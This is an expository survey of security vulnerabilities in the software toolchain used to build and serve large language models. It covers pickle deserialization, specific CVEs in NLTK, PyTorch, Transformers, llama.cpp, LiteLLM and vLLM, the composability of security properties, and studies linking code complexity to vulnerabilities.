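# Why the growing complexity of LLM development toolchains makes systematic vulnerability analysis hard

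## What an LLM toolchain contains and what it means to analyse it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The finished model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The LLM toolchain is the set of libraries, frameworks and services that developers use to prepare data and then train, package and serve a model. It contains a great deal of ordinary software. A component is one separately maintained piece of the toolchain, such as a data loader or a training framework. Components exchange artefacts, which are files other than ordinary source code, such as datasets, saved weights and prompt templates.

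Like other software, the toolchain has vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a security property the system should have, for example by reading private files or taking over a server. Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which a user words a request so that the model itself misbehaves. Security researchers have decades of practice finding flaws in single programs, but it is less clear how well that practice carries over to a chain of many programs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Model Supply Chain* that the work gets harder as the chain grows.

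Definitions of an LLM toolchain vary. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a "toolchain module" of software development tools, hardware platforms and external tools, and noted that earlier surveys had rarely discussed its security. Later that year, Wang and colleagues put hardware and datasets in separate categories and defined the toolchain as AI frameworks, tools for curating data and optimising models, and application frameworks such as LangChain. Both definitions include the software used to take a model from raw data to a running service.

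### From raw text to a running service

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to trace a model through every step. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents an exception, two open models with 8 and 70 billion weights from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The team lists fourteen code repositories and links to others for special purposes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open model, calls the complete record of a model's stages, checkpoints, datapoints and dependencies its "model flow".

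The work on Apertus began with scripts that downloaded text, images and audio from archives, public interfaces and long lists of web addresses. Other programs then decoded the files, dropped broken records and converted the rest to Arrow or WebDataset, two formats for large datasets. One raw collection, MINT-1T, took up about 700 terabytes. Some of the web addresses pointed to sites on security blocklists, and repeated requests to them eventually led internet providers to block an IP address that unrelated research jobs at CSCS also used. The team paused the downloads and built a filtering proxy, which added another component to the toolchain.

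Next, a tokenizer turns the data into numbers. The Apertus text tokenizer represents text as a sequence of numbers, each identifying one of its 131,072 entries. For images and audio, the team adopted two tokenizers from other research projects, both of which are neural networks. The output goes into indexed files, which a data loader streams to the training program.

Developers rarely write training code from scratch. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains that they use a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, which runs the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). A distributed training framework splits the job across many machines. The Apertus team used its own modified copy (a fork) of Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA built on PyTorch. The team started from the weights of Apertus 1.0 and trained the smaller model on 256 nodes of the Alps supercomputer and the larger one on 512.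 The jobs ran in containers (packaged software environments), which the team derived from NVIDIA's images and patched for the project. The supercomputing centre also upgraded the operating system and the GPU driver during the project.

A training run periodically saves a checkpoint of its state so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A full checkpoint of the larger Apertus model takes about 1.2 terabytes, or 132 gigabytes without the optimizer state, which is needed only for further training. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. For reinforcement learning, the team used verl, a framework in which some machines generate answers while others update the weights. A separate cluster ran code in a sandbox and computed rewards.

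Many operators quantize the model before deployment, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. OnPrem.ai, one of fifteen organisations that tested the Apertus weights before release, found that using eight bits barely reduced accuracy. Using four bits in the attention layers of the smaller model produced invalid numbers. A mixed scheme, with four bits only in the less sensitive layers, fits the larger model into 49 GiB, which is small enough for a single GPU.

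An inference engine then loads the weights and answers requests. It stores intermediate results in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for text that several requests share. Apertus runs on vLLM, and *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) also covers SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy. A gateway usually sits in front of the engine. This server receives requests from outside, typically checks who sent them and passes them on. The Apertus team runs its own gateway and also measured five other providers that serve the same model from their own installations.

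The same software can be used at more than one of these steps. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the report on a family of Portuguese models, lists the inference engine vLLM as the tool for generating and labelling training data, at the start of the chain. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a data-preparation library that reaches more than 100 model providers through LiteLLM, a gateway. Google says developers need frameworks both to build a model and to run it. A flaw in an inference engine or a framework can therefore affect both ends of the chain.

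### Why the parts resist a single method

Much of the toolchain is written in Python, but the parts that need to be fast use other languages. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) lists Hugging Face's inference server as a combination of Rust, Python and gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. GPU code adds another language. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-transcription model that runs on vLLM. Its developers rewrote one kernel, a function that runs on the GPU, in NVIDIA's CUDA language and merged others. They kept a change only if its output was identical bit for bit or a benchmark score stayed within the noise. This is a sensible check on accuracy, but it doesn't test how a kernel handles hostile input.

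Analysts have no source code for some parts of the toolchain. NVIDIA distributes several of its core mathematical libraries only in compiled form, and Wang and colleagues describe proprietary hardware designs and firmware as a black box in which flaws or backdoors may stay hidden. Users also depend on the vendor to fix such parts. During the Apertus 1.0 project, for example, HPE, the maker of the supercomputer's network, corrected a communication protocol that large training runs relied on.

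Configuration files change what a system does, but they are easy to overlook because they look like settings. In a pre-release version of the larger Apertus model, a faulty generation configuration let the model keep writing past the end of a tool call and invent the tool's result. OnPrem.ai traced the failure, and correcting the configuration fixed it.

Some artefacts behave like programs. A chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format a model expects, usually contains conditions and loops. In Apertus, a flag in the template switches on the model's reasoning mode. Some model file formats also store executable code alongside the weights, and the framework runs this code much as a Java runtime runs Java bytecode. Google therefore advises developers to treat models as programs. An analyst who reads only the source repositories will miss any code inside a downloaded model.

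Components that work correctly on their own can also fail when combined. The hosting company Infomaniak contributed code that runs the Apertus image and audio tokenizers inside vLLM. When the Apertus team reviewed the code, they found that batching several images or clips changed the resulting tokens, because the shorter items needed padding. This was a quality fault rather than a vulnerability, but it arose from the way two components interacted, so reviewing either one alone would probably not have caught it.

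### The vocabulary of vulnerability analysis

A disclosed vulnerability usually receives a CVE, a numbered entry in a public list of known vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2023-1177 concerns MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments. According to Wang and colleagues, it gave unauthorised access to files outside the intended directory. This type of weakness is called path traversal. Each such type is a CWE, so one CWE covers many CVEs. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

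Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine over a network, is among the most serious outcomes of a vulnerability. Wang and colleagues describe an example in PyTorch's system for calls between training machines (CVE-2024-5480), where one machine could send another a function to run without proper restrictions. The severity depends on the trust boundary, the point at which a program must stop assuming that its input is safe. Machines inside a closed cluster send each other functions as a normal part of distributed computing, but a stranger who can reach the same port could use it to run malicious code.

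Static analysis, one of the two main ways to look for flaws, examines code without running it. For example, the static analyser Precli has a rule called *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in pickle Module*, which covers code that loads Python's pickle files without validation and links it to the weakness category CWE-502. Such a rule can find the risky line quickly, but it cannot easily establish whether a file from an untrusted source will ever reach that line.

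Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures. It needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether a result counts as a failure. The simplest oracle counts a crash as a failure. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) instead uses disagreement between different implementations of pickle as its oracle. A good oracle is harder to write for an LLM service because its answers may vary from one run to the next.

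A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It doesn't identify flaws itself, but operators can use it to check whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects their software. Forks make this harder, because an entry for Megatron-LM gives little information about what a team has changed in its own copy.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

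Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file, and PyTorch adopted it for saving models. It is also the best-known case of unsafe deserialization, which means turning received bytes back into program objects in a way that can run code hidden in them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens.

1. When a program saves an object, Python writes a series of small instructions for rebuilding it. Functions and classes go into the file by name only, without their code.
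2. When another program loads the file, an interpreter inside Python, the pickle machine, carries out the instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the most recent item first. Most instructions just place numbers, text or lists there.
3. Some instructions name a function or class. The pickle machine imports it from the software on the loading computer and puts it on the stack.
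4. Others take a function and its arguments off the stack and call the function. The result goes back on the stack.
5. When the instructions end, the program receives the top item as the loaded object.

The fourth step has legitimate uses, such as calling a library's own function to rebuild an array of weights. But the format does not limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. The call happens during loading, before the receiving program has an object to inspect. The file does not need to contain a malicious function, because the dangerous one is already on the victim's computer. The official documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns users to "only unpickle data you trust" and adds that loading JSON, a text format for plain data, does not in itself create this risk.

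Safer formats and loaders exist. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code-based formats such as pickle from data-based ones such as Safetensors and GGUF, which restrict a file to predefined kinds of content. PyTorch now defaults to a "weights-only" loader that permits a short list of functions and refuses the rest. Kellas and colleagues checked this loader against 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In 15.4% of the repositories, at least one model needed a function that the loader forbids. Some library maintainers, including those of the text-processing library flair, have switched the protection off so that their models keep loading.

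Pickle files are still in use, but estimates of how common they are differ widely. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference doesn't establish a decline, because the later study left out older repositories and checked doubtful files instead of relying on file extensions. The figures would both fit a gradual shift, with most new models using safer formats while old pickle files stay in use.

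### The 2024 claim and its proposed remedies

Systematic vulnerability analysis means finding flaws across the whole toolchain, judging how severe each one is in the setting where the component runs, and getting them all fixed, including on machines that still run the old version. A publicly disclosed flaw that remains in a running system is a known unpatched vulnerability, or n-day. A thorough audit of vLLM would be useful, but it would cover only one project and would not show what happens when vLLM runs with a tokenizer, a model file and a gateway from other teams.

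Wang and colleagues write in section 4.3 of their research agenda: "As the LLM toolchain grows in complexity, conducting systematic vulnerability analyses becomes increasingly challenging." They add that every component, from data preprocessing to serving, brings potential risks, and that the difficulty is in developing comprehensive methods to identify, assess and mitigate vulnerabilities across such varied tools. They cite three earlier studies in the passage but do not measure the toolchain's complexity or the difficulty of analysing it. A research agenda does not have to include such measurements, but the claim remains a hypothesis until someone makes them.

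If every component could be audited separately, doubling the number of components would only double the work. The analysis becomes harder, not just longer, if flaws arise where components meet or if their severity depends on what surrounds them, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of components. The fourteen repositories in the Apertus list form 91 possible pairs. Most of those pairs never interact, so fewer of them matter, but finding out which ones do is part of the analysis.

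The agenda proposes scanners made for LLM development, able to handle AI frameworks, distributed systems and data pipelines, and a central database of vulnerabilities in LLM tools. For the related problem of dependencies, Wang and colleagues propose SBOMs for the toolchain and dependency mapping, which would trace how a flaw in one component affects the components that rely on it. They model the whole supply chain as a network of components and dependencies. These proposals would help most with finding flaws and working out whom they affect. Maintainers would still have to write patches, and operators would still have to install them.

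Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Catalogues of disclosed vulnerabilities list only what people have found and reported. Dependency maps show which packages and model files rely on which others. Researchers compare code across projects to look for vulnerability variants, in which the same failure mechanism reappears in another module or project, whether or not anyone copied the code. Tests on running software can expose failures that are hard to see in the source code. Internet scans count publicly reachable systems, and decoy servers record what attackers try. Incident reports describe attacks on real organisations but are usually incomplete. Repair records show how long fixes took and whether they worked.

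## How risk accumulates from data preparation through training to serving

A flaw in one part of the toolchain matters more if its effects can spread to other parts. In their 2024 agenda, Wang and colleagues describe this spread with a simple model, S = (C, D), where S is the supply chain, C is its set of components and D is the set of dependencies between them. The components are five categories: computing resources (R), tools (T), datasets (also labelled D), models (M) and applications (A). A dependency such as d_TM runs from tools to models and means that a problem in a tool can affect a model.

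The agenda lists nine dependencies. Four of them cover most of the path from raw data to a running service:

- Tools to datasets (d_TD): a faulty data-processing tool can damage the dataset it produces, and with it any model that learns from that dataset.
- Tools to models (d_TM): developers reuse the same frameworks and libraries for many models, so one vulnerability can affect them all.
- Computing resources to models (d_RM): a compromised machine can alter whatever it trains. Wang and colleagues cite CVE-2023-31029, a flaw in the management controller of NVIDIA's DGX A100 servers that let attackers run code remotely without logging in. A backdoor in the controller's firmware could control all the software on the server, including the model and its training data.
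- Models to applications (d_MA): an application can inherit the weaknesses of the model inside it.

The other five link tools to other tools, tools to applications, datasets to other datasets, datasets to models, and models to other models. Risk can spread through these links in sequence, which the agenda calls a chain reaction. For example, a flaw in a server can compromise a model, which can then affect many applications.

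All nine dependencies run forward along the chain or stay within one category. None runs from datasets or models back to tools, so on a strict reading a malicious model could harm only other models and applications. But a malicious pickle file can take over the program that loads it. Adding a dependency from models to tools would show that a malicious model can reach tools and, through them, datasets. Wang and colleagues discuss attacks through model files elsewhere in the agenda, so the gap is only in their notation.

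The notation also leaves out people. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each risk as someone in a particular role taking a risky action on a component. Its literature review counted 8 works on risks in the toolchain and 218 on risks in artefacts such as data and models. The paper classes code libraries as artefacts, so the real imbalance is probably smaller. Together, the notation and this description of risk suggest asking what the developers of each stage trusted, who could influence it, and what a flaw would pass to the next stage.

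### Data preparation

NLTK, the Natural Language Toolkit, is a Python library for processing text. It can split text into sentences using language data that it downloads in separate packages. Up to version 3.8.1, some of these packages contained pickle files, so a malicious package could run code on the computer that loaded it. This flaw, CVE-2024-39705, has a severity score of 7.5 in *GHSA-cgvx-9447-vcch* (2024), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities.

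NLTK treated anything its downloader fetched as safe. According to Snyk's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) Affecting nltk package, versions [0,3.8.2)* (2024), an attacker would need control over the NLTK data index, the list the downloader uses. OSV also files the flaw under CWE-300, a category for communication channels open to outsiders, which suggests that someone who intercepted the download might do the same damage. Neither attack would require changing the training text.

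Megatron-LM, the training framework that the Apertus team forked, shows how such a package could get into the preparation of a training set. In a version from mid-2024, NVIDIA's *preprocess_data.py* (2022), the script that converts text for pretraining, worked as follows when an operator turned on sentence splitting:

1. The script downloaded NLTK's "punkt" package.
2. It started several worker processes, and each one loaded the package's pickle file for the chosen language.
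3. The workers then read the training text, which was in JSON format, and split it into sentences.
4. Further workers turned the sentences into numbers and wrote them to indexed files for the training program.

Malicious code in the package would have run in the second step, before the workers read any training text, so a scan of the dataset would not have detected it. But the script loaded the package only when sentence splitting was on, and it was off by default. An SBOM that listed NLTK would look the same whether splitting was on or off, although the machine was exposed through this route only when it was on.

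Code running in the workers could change, remove or add documents before the script wrote its output. The training program receives only token numbers and has no obvious way to detect that they don't match the original text. The attacker could also copy any passwords or access keys available to the job, which may give access to other machines. This route doesn't depend on the data, and the tools-to-datasets link doesn't capture it.

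NLTK's failure to check downloads led to more vulnerabilities later. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-14009* (2026), published in February, describes how the downloader unpacked archives without checking them, so Python files inside could run when a program imported them. Ubuntu gives this flaw the maximum score of 10. In March, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2237* (2026) reported that a malicious index could make NLTK create or overwrite files outside its own directory. In August, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3735* (2026) reported a flaw in the pickle loaders that were supposed to be safe. They accepted any function from approved modules, and some of these modules contained functions that could run commands. A search for unsafe pickle calls could have found the original flaw, but it would have missed the problems with archives and the index.

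### Training

Training often starts from someone else's weights or resumes from a saved checkpoint. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to load and fine-tune models, had a function that fetched a checkpoint from a repository and passed data from it to Python's pickle loader. The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-3568 Detail* (2024) warns that an attacker could disguise a malicious file as a harmless checkpoint and have it run code during normal training. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* gives the flaw a score of 9.6 and lists versions 4.13.0 through 4.37 as affected.

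Because the function trusted the repository, anyone who could publish a tempting checkpoint, or change one that a team already used, could exploit it. But the function belonged to the library's TensorFlow classes, so a team that worked only in PyTorch would not normally have called it. As with NLTK, the version number alone does not show whether a particular system was at risk.

PyTorch's weights-only loader reduces this kind of risk by blocking most functions, but it has had flaws. OSV's *PyTorch* entry GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6 describes a way to run code even when weights-only loading is on. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes another flaw in the loader, in which a malicious checkpoint corrupts memory and may lead to code execution. Teams that followed PyTorch's safety advice still had to install later updates to get the protection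 they expected.

Training also depends on trust between machines, because some frameworks let them exchange whole Python objects or functions. PyTorch's developers designed these features for private networks. The project's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, explains that the features include no authorisation or encryption, for performance reasons. They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it. The policy warns that anyone who can reach the network can therefore run any code with the same permissions as the person who started PyTorch.

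This design is reasonable for a well-isolated cluster, but it makes the cluster's safety depend on every machine and user on the network, not only on the training code. If an attacker uses a malicious package to take over a data-preparation job on the same network, they may be able to reach the training machines directly, without hiding anything in the dataset, because no network boundary separates the two stages of the workflow.

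Treating the network as the only barrier also makes it hard to agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* reproduces a notice withdrawing a report about PyTorch's remote-call system because it "describes known functionality". In 2024, Wang and colleagues noted that no one had comprehensively studied the risks in distributed training frameworks, even though they were widely used.

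Training passes a checkpoint to the next stage. An attacker who controls the process that writes it can alter the weights, or add code if the format allows it. Risk doesn't have to grow at every step. If a team converts the checkpoint to Safetensors on a separate, isolated machine, code hidden in a pickle file won't reach the servers. But altered weights will survive the conversion, because the new format includes no check that the values are correct.

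### Serving

The inference engine llama.cpp loads model files in GGUF, a data-only format. The engine is written in C and C++, where a small memory error can crash a program or sometimes let an attacker take control of it. NVD's *CVE-2024-41130 Detail* (2024) records one such error, which the developers fixed in build b3427.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* that when the engine read a corrupted file, it could fail to set aside memory for one of the names in it, leaving the pointer to that name empty. Later code followed the pointer without checking it first when comparing the name with other text, an error that usually causes a crash. CERT.hr's *CVE-2024-41130* (2024) lists a score of 5.4, with no effect on confidentiality and a low effect on integrity and availability. This is far less serious than a pickle file that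 runs an attacker's commands, so the switch to a data-only format did help, but developers still had to write a parser that can handle any file a stranger might supply.

The gateway LiteLLM had a more serious flaw, CVE-2024-2952. A model's weights usually come with a tokenizer settings file, which can include a chat template. LiteLLM ran this template through Jinja, a Python template engine, without adequate restrictions. NVD's *CVE-2024-2952 Detail* (2024) states that a malicious settings file could therefore run code on the server. *CVE-2024-2952* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and lists versions before 1.34.42 as vulnerable.

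The settings file is JSON, so loading it was safe. The danger arose when LiteLLM then treated text from the file as a small program. A scanner that sorts files into safe and unsafe formats would have passed this file. Wang and colleagues recommend using only trusted templates or running templates in a sandbox, and both measures require someone to recognise first that a template can be code.

The consequences depend on what the server can reach. A gateway handles users' requests and often stores keys for paid model providers, so a takeover may harm its operator more than a crash in one inference engine would. Risk can also pass from serving back to data preparation. The data-preparation library CuratorKIT reaches model providers through LiteLLM, and developers may use the answers to train the next model, so a compromised gateway could alter that model's training data.

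In all four vulnerabilities, a malicious file can compromise the program that reads it. The files are an NLTK package, a checkpoint, a GGUF model and a tokenizer's settings, and developers might reasonably think of each as data. The nine dependencies leave out this backward link from file to program. To trace risk through the toolchain, an analyst therefore has to record which programs read each file as well as which made it.

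### An illustrative calculation

The more components a toolchain has, the more likely it is that at least one contains an exploitable flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a toolchain has 50 components and each has a 2% chance of containing an unknown flaw that an attacker could exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 50 components are sound is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one flaw is about 64%.

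With 100 components, the chance rises to about 87% and can't rise much further, but the number of pairs keeps growing. n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 components form 1,225 pairs and 100 form 4,950. If each of the 50 components has two versions in use, there are 2^50 possible versions of the whole system, or about a quadrillion. Most would never exist, and nobody would test them all, but with so many possibilities, testing one installation reveals little about the others.

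The weakest assumption in this example is that flaws in different components are independent. Many components rely on the same libraries, and developers copy code between projects. Suppose instead that each component has a 1% chance of a flaw in its own code, and that all 50 use one library with a 1% chance of a flaw. Each component still has close to a 2% chance of being vulnerable, but there is now a 1% chance that a flaw in the library makes all 50 vulnerable at once.

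| Source of the flaws (illustrative) | Chance of at least one vulnerable component | Chance of ten or more at once | Average number of vulnerable components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent code only | 64% | about 1 in 20 million | 1 |
| Half own code, half shared library | 40% | about 1% | 1 |
| Shared library only | 2% | 2% | 1 |

Sharing code makes it more likely that a toolchain has no flaws, but it also makes a widespread failure much more likely. The expected number of flaws is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show this difference. The difference matters because an operator can usually switch off or replace one vulnerable component, but ten vulnerable components at once might stop the whole service.

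Shared code also changes what an analyst can learn from finding a flaw. If flaws are independent, finding one in a data loader doesn't change the inference engine's 2% chance of being vulnerable. In the mixed case, it raises that chance to about 51%, because the flaw may well come from the common library. One repair may be enough if every project installs the library as a separate package, but if some projects have copied and modified the code, someone has to find each copy.

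None of this gives the probability of a successful attack, because an attacker may need to exploit several flaws in sequence or may be unable to reach the vulnerable component. The 2% figure is also based on the assumption that a component's exploitability is fixed, but the NLTK and PyTorch examples show that it depends heavily on configuration and network access.

### Why safe components can be unsafe together

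Counting pairs matters because safe components don't always produce a safe system, as computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Daryl McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties*, studied a property meant to keep secrets from leaking. Roughly, a system has this property if nothing that ordinary users can see reveals what secret inputs it has received. McCullough showed that two systems can each have the property and lose it when connected.

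A simplified version of the example uses two machines that count secret messages. Machine A receives secret messages and also sends some of its own at random. At some point it stops and publicly announces whether the total number of messages sent and received was odd or even. An ordinary user can't see how many messages A sent, so the announcement reveals nothing about how many it received. Machine B works the same way and is safe for the same reason.

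Now suppose the machines are connected so that each sends its random messages to the other, and both stop counting at the same signal. Every message between them appears in both counts. If m messages pass between them and s secret messages also reach A from outside, A's total is m + s and B's is m. The random messages no longer hide the secret ones, because m cancels out when the two counts are compared. If the two announcements differ, s must be odd, so an ordinary user knows that at least one secret message has arrived.

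The result rules out a general argument that a system is safe because its parts are safe, but it concerns secrecy in abstract machines and doesn't prove that any particular LLM toolchain is insecure. McCullough also proposed a stricter property called restrictiveness. If two systems have it, the system formed by connecting them has it too. Composition is manageable if designers choose properties that are preserved in this way, but this usually places stricter demands on each part.

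CVE-2025-47277, a vulnerability in the inference engine vLLM, shows a similar problem. An optional vLLM feature spread work across several machines and passed KV-cache data between them. The developers intended its control service to be reachable only on a private network, at an address the operator chose. They built the service on TCPStore, a part of PyTorch that processes use to coordinate. But according to NVD, TCPStore deliberately listens on every network interface, whatever address the operator supplies, and uses that address only when connecting to other machines.

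On a server with both a private and a public connection, the service could be exposed on the public one. It also deserialized the data it received, so an attacker who reached it could take control of the server, according to GitLab. The problem affected only vLLM's older V0 engine, and only when this feature was in use. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* records that version 0.8.5 fixed it by forcing TCPStore to use the private connection.

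PyTorch's behaviour was intentional, and its security policy told users to keep distributed features on internal networks. vLLM's documentation gave similar advice. Each project's design was defensible on its own, but vLLM relied on a restriction that PyTorch did not provide. Someone reviewing only vLLM's code would have seen an address setting that appeared to limit access. To find the flaw, the reviewer had to know what PyTorch did with the address.

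Software engineers have a standard approach to this problem called assume-guarantee reasoning. They write down what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees, then check that something in the system guarantees each assumption. For vLLM, the assumption would be that only machines on the private network can reach the control service. The work grows with the number of actual connections rather than with all 1,225 possible pairs, so the approach is more realistic for a large toolchain. But it depends on developers writing down their assumptions accurately, and, as the address setting shows, they can easily misjudge a component they didn't write.

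In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) similarly treat each stage of an LLM system's lifecycle as a security boundary and argue that defences against individual attacks rarely combine to protect the full system. For example, stopping a model from memorising private data doesn't stop a search tool from giving it documents that the user has no right to see. Most of their survey concerns attacks on model behaviour, so it offers only indirect support for conclusions about the surrounding software.

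### Does complex code have more vulnerabilities?

The 2024 agenda claims that complex systems are harder to analyse. This is easily confused with the claim that they contain more vulnerabilities, which sounds plausible and which software engineers tested long before LLMs existed. They usually measured complexity within individual files or functions. A common metric, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code, so each additional "if" or loop raises the score.

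In *Is Complexity Really the Enemy of Software Security?*, Yonghee Shin and Laurie Williams (2008) compared nine complexity metrics with security problems in the JavaScript engine of the Mozilla browser project. The strongest correlation was 0.30, so even the best metric accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Shin and Williams described the correlations as weak and suggested that security might need different measures of complexity.

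Later work found a more useful signal by combining complexity with other measures. Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel in Red Hat's operating system. They measured how complex files were, how often they changed, and how developers worked on them. Of 28 metrics, 24 distinguished vulnerable files from others in both projects. Models using all three kinds of metric found over 80% of the known vulnerable files, with a false-positive rate below 25%.

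A model that finds most vulnerable files can still leave inspectors with many false alarms. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 files are vulnerable. A model that finds 80% of them will flag 24, but a false-positive rate of 25% adds about 242 files with no known vulnerability. Only about one flagged file in eleven would be vulnerable. In *Can Traditional Fault Prediction Models Be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, Shin and Williams (2013) reported a similar problem. Their model found 83% of the vulnerable files in Firefox, but only 12% of the files it flagged were vulnerable. A model trained to predict ordinary bugs did almost as well, which suggests that the metrics detect error-prone code in general rather than security flaws in particular.

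Studies at Microsoft had the opposite difficulty. *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) found that conventional metrics for Windows Vista produced fairly reliable warnings but missed most vulnerable components. *Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Morrison, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) repeated the approach on two Windows releases. About 75% of the compiled files that the models flagged were vulnerable, but the models found only about 20% of all vulnerable files. Compiled files often contained more than a million lines of code, too many to inspect by hand. Predictions for individual source files were even less accurate.

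These studies modestly support the idea that complex code has more vulnerabilities, but they can't show that complexity is the cause. Large files tend to score higher on many metrics and also have more room for mistakes, while popular code attracts more attention from security researchers. The data also include only vulnerabilities that someone has found. If complexity makes flaws harder to find, as the agenda suggests, the most complex files may have more undiscovered flaws, which would make the measured correlation too low.

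The metrics are also poorly suited to the flaws in LLM toolchains. Loading a checkpoint with pickle takes one line of code and adds almost nothing to a file's complexity score. The vLLM flaw came from a wrong belief about another project's network behaviour, and counting branches in either project would not reveal it. A more relevant finding comes from Windows Vista, where Zimmermann and colleagues used the actual dependencies between components to predict vulnerabilities. They found substantially more of the vulnerable components than with conventional metrics, although more of the warnings were wrong. A similar study of LLM toolchains would need to record which components call each other and which files they exchange.

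## What catalogues of disclosed vulnerabilities show

Researchers were finding flaws in machine-learning software years before ChatGPT, and some already blamed the software's complexity. The first studies audited a few programs. Later ones gathered hundreds or thousands of published vulnerability records and sorted them by the cause and location of the flaw. These catalogues are an obvious way to test the 2024 claim.

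### The first audits of deep-learning frameworks

*Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Suciu and colleagues, 2017) studied bugs in the programs that process machine learning data, at a time when most research on attacking machine learning concerned misleading data. The researchers used American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer that favours inputs that reach new parts of a program. Three of the bugs they found received CVE numbers. The researchers argued that attacks through such bugs can be more powerful than attacks that only alter the input data.

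Later that year, *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined three frameworks and measured their complexity in lines of code and dependencies. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines and 97 dependencies, Torch had 590,000 and 48, and Caffe had only 127,000 lines but 137 dependencies. The team found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers.

All 15 vulnerabilities were in libraries that the frameworks relied on. Eleven were in OpenCV, an image-processing library used with both Caffe and Torch. One of these, which an audit of Caffe's own code would have missed, let the researchers use a malformed image to take control of a machine running a sample Caffe program.

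Xiao and colleagues concluded that complexity generally raises the risk of vulnerabilities, but their figures don't show that more code means more flaws. TensorFlow had the most code and only 2 of the 15 flaws, while Caffe had the least code and was exposed to 13. Caffe did have the most dependencies, which may be the better measure of complexity. However, a sample of three frameworks, with most of the flaws in one library, is too small to establish how complexity affects risk.

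The audit also found that image classifiers are hard to test by fuzzing. A fuzzer like American Fuzzy Lop relies on differences in the paths that inputs take through a program. In an image classifier, almost every image takes the same path, because each one goes through the same layers of arithmetic. The fuzzer therefore gets little guidance and can miss an error as simple as a division by zero. The difficulty comes from too little branching, which is almost the opposite of what people usually mean by complexity.

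These audits did not quickly change the direction of the field. He, Meng and colleagues (2019) still organised their survey, *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems*, around four attacks on models: copying a model, recovering its training data, poisoning that data, and feeding the model misleading inputs.

### How reporting habits distort the counts

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, studied five projects on a much larger scale. They collected records from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and searched the projects' code changes for fixes that looked security-related. Two authors then reviewed the results by hand. The data run to 10 January 2023.

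| Project | Lines of C, C++ and Python code | NVD records | Vulnerabilities identified by Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2.95 million | 407 | 2,154 |
| PyTorch | 1.99 million | 1 | 217 |
| OpenCV | 1.41 million | 35 | 563 |
| Keras | 0.19 million | 0 | 45 |
| Caffe | 0.07 million | 0 | 70 |

The NVD listed 407 times as many vulnerabilities for TensorFlow as for PyTorch, a framework about two-thirds its size. The search of code changes reduced the ratio to about ten to one. Lai and colleagues point out that only TensorFlow maintained its own security advisories. Database counts make a project that announces its flaws look worse than one that fixes them without announcing them.

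The number of official TensorFlow vulnerability records rose from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. The paper calls this growth unprecedented and treats it as a sign of expanding risk. The growth may also reflect more searching and more thorough reporting, since the framework probably did not become twelve times as dangerous in just over two years.

Caffe's count of zero has another explanation. Databases file a flaw under the component that contains it. Xiao and colleagues broke into a Caffe program through a flaw in OpenCV, so the CVE is listed under OpenCV. A system made of many components can therefore be vulnerable in many ways without having any records under its own name.

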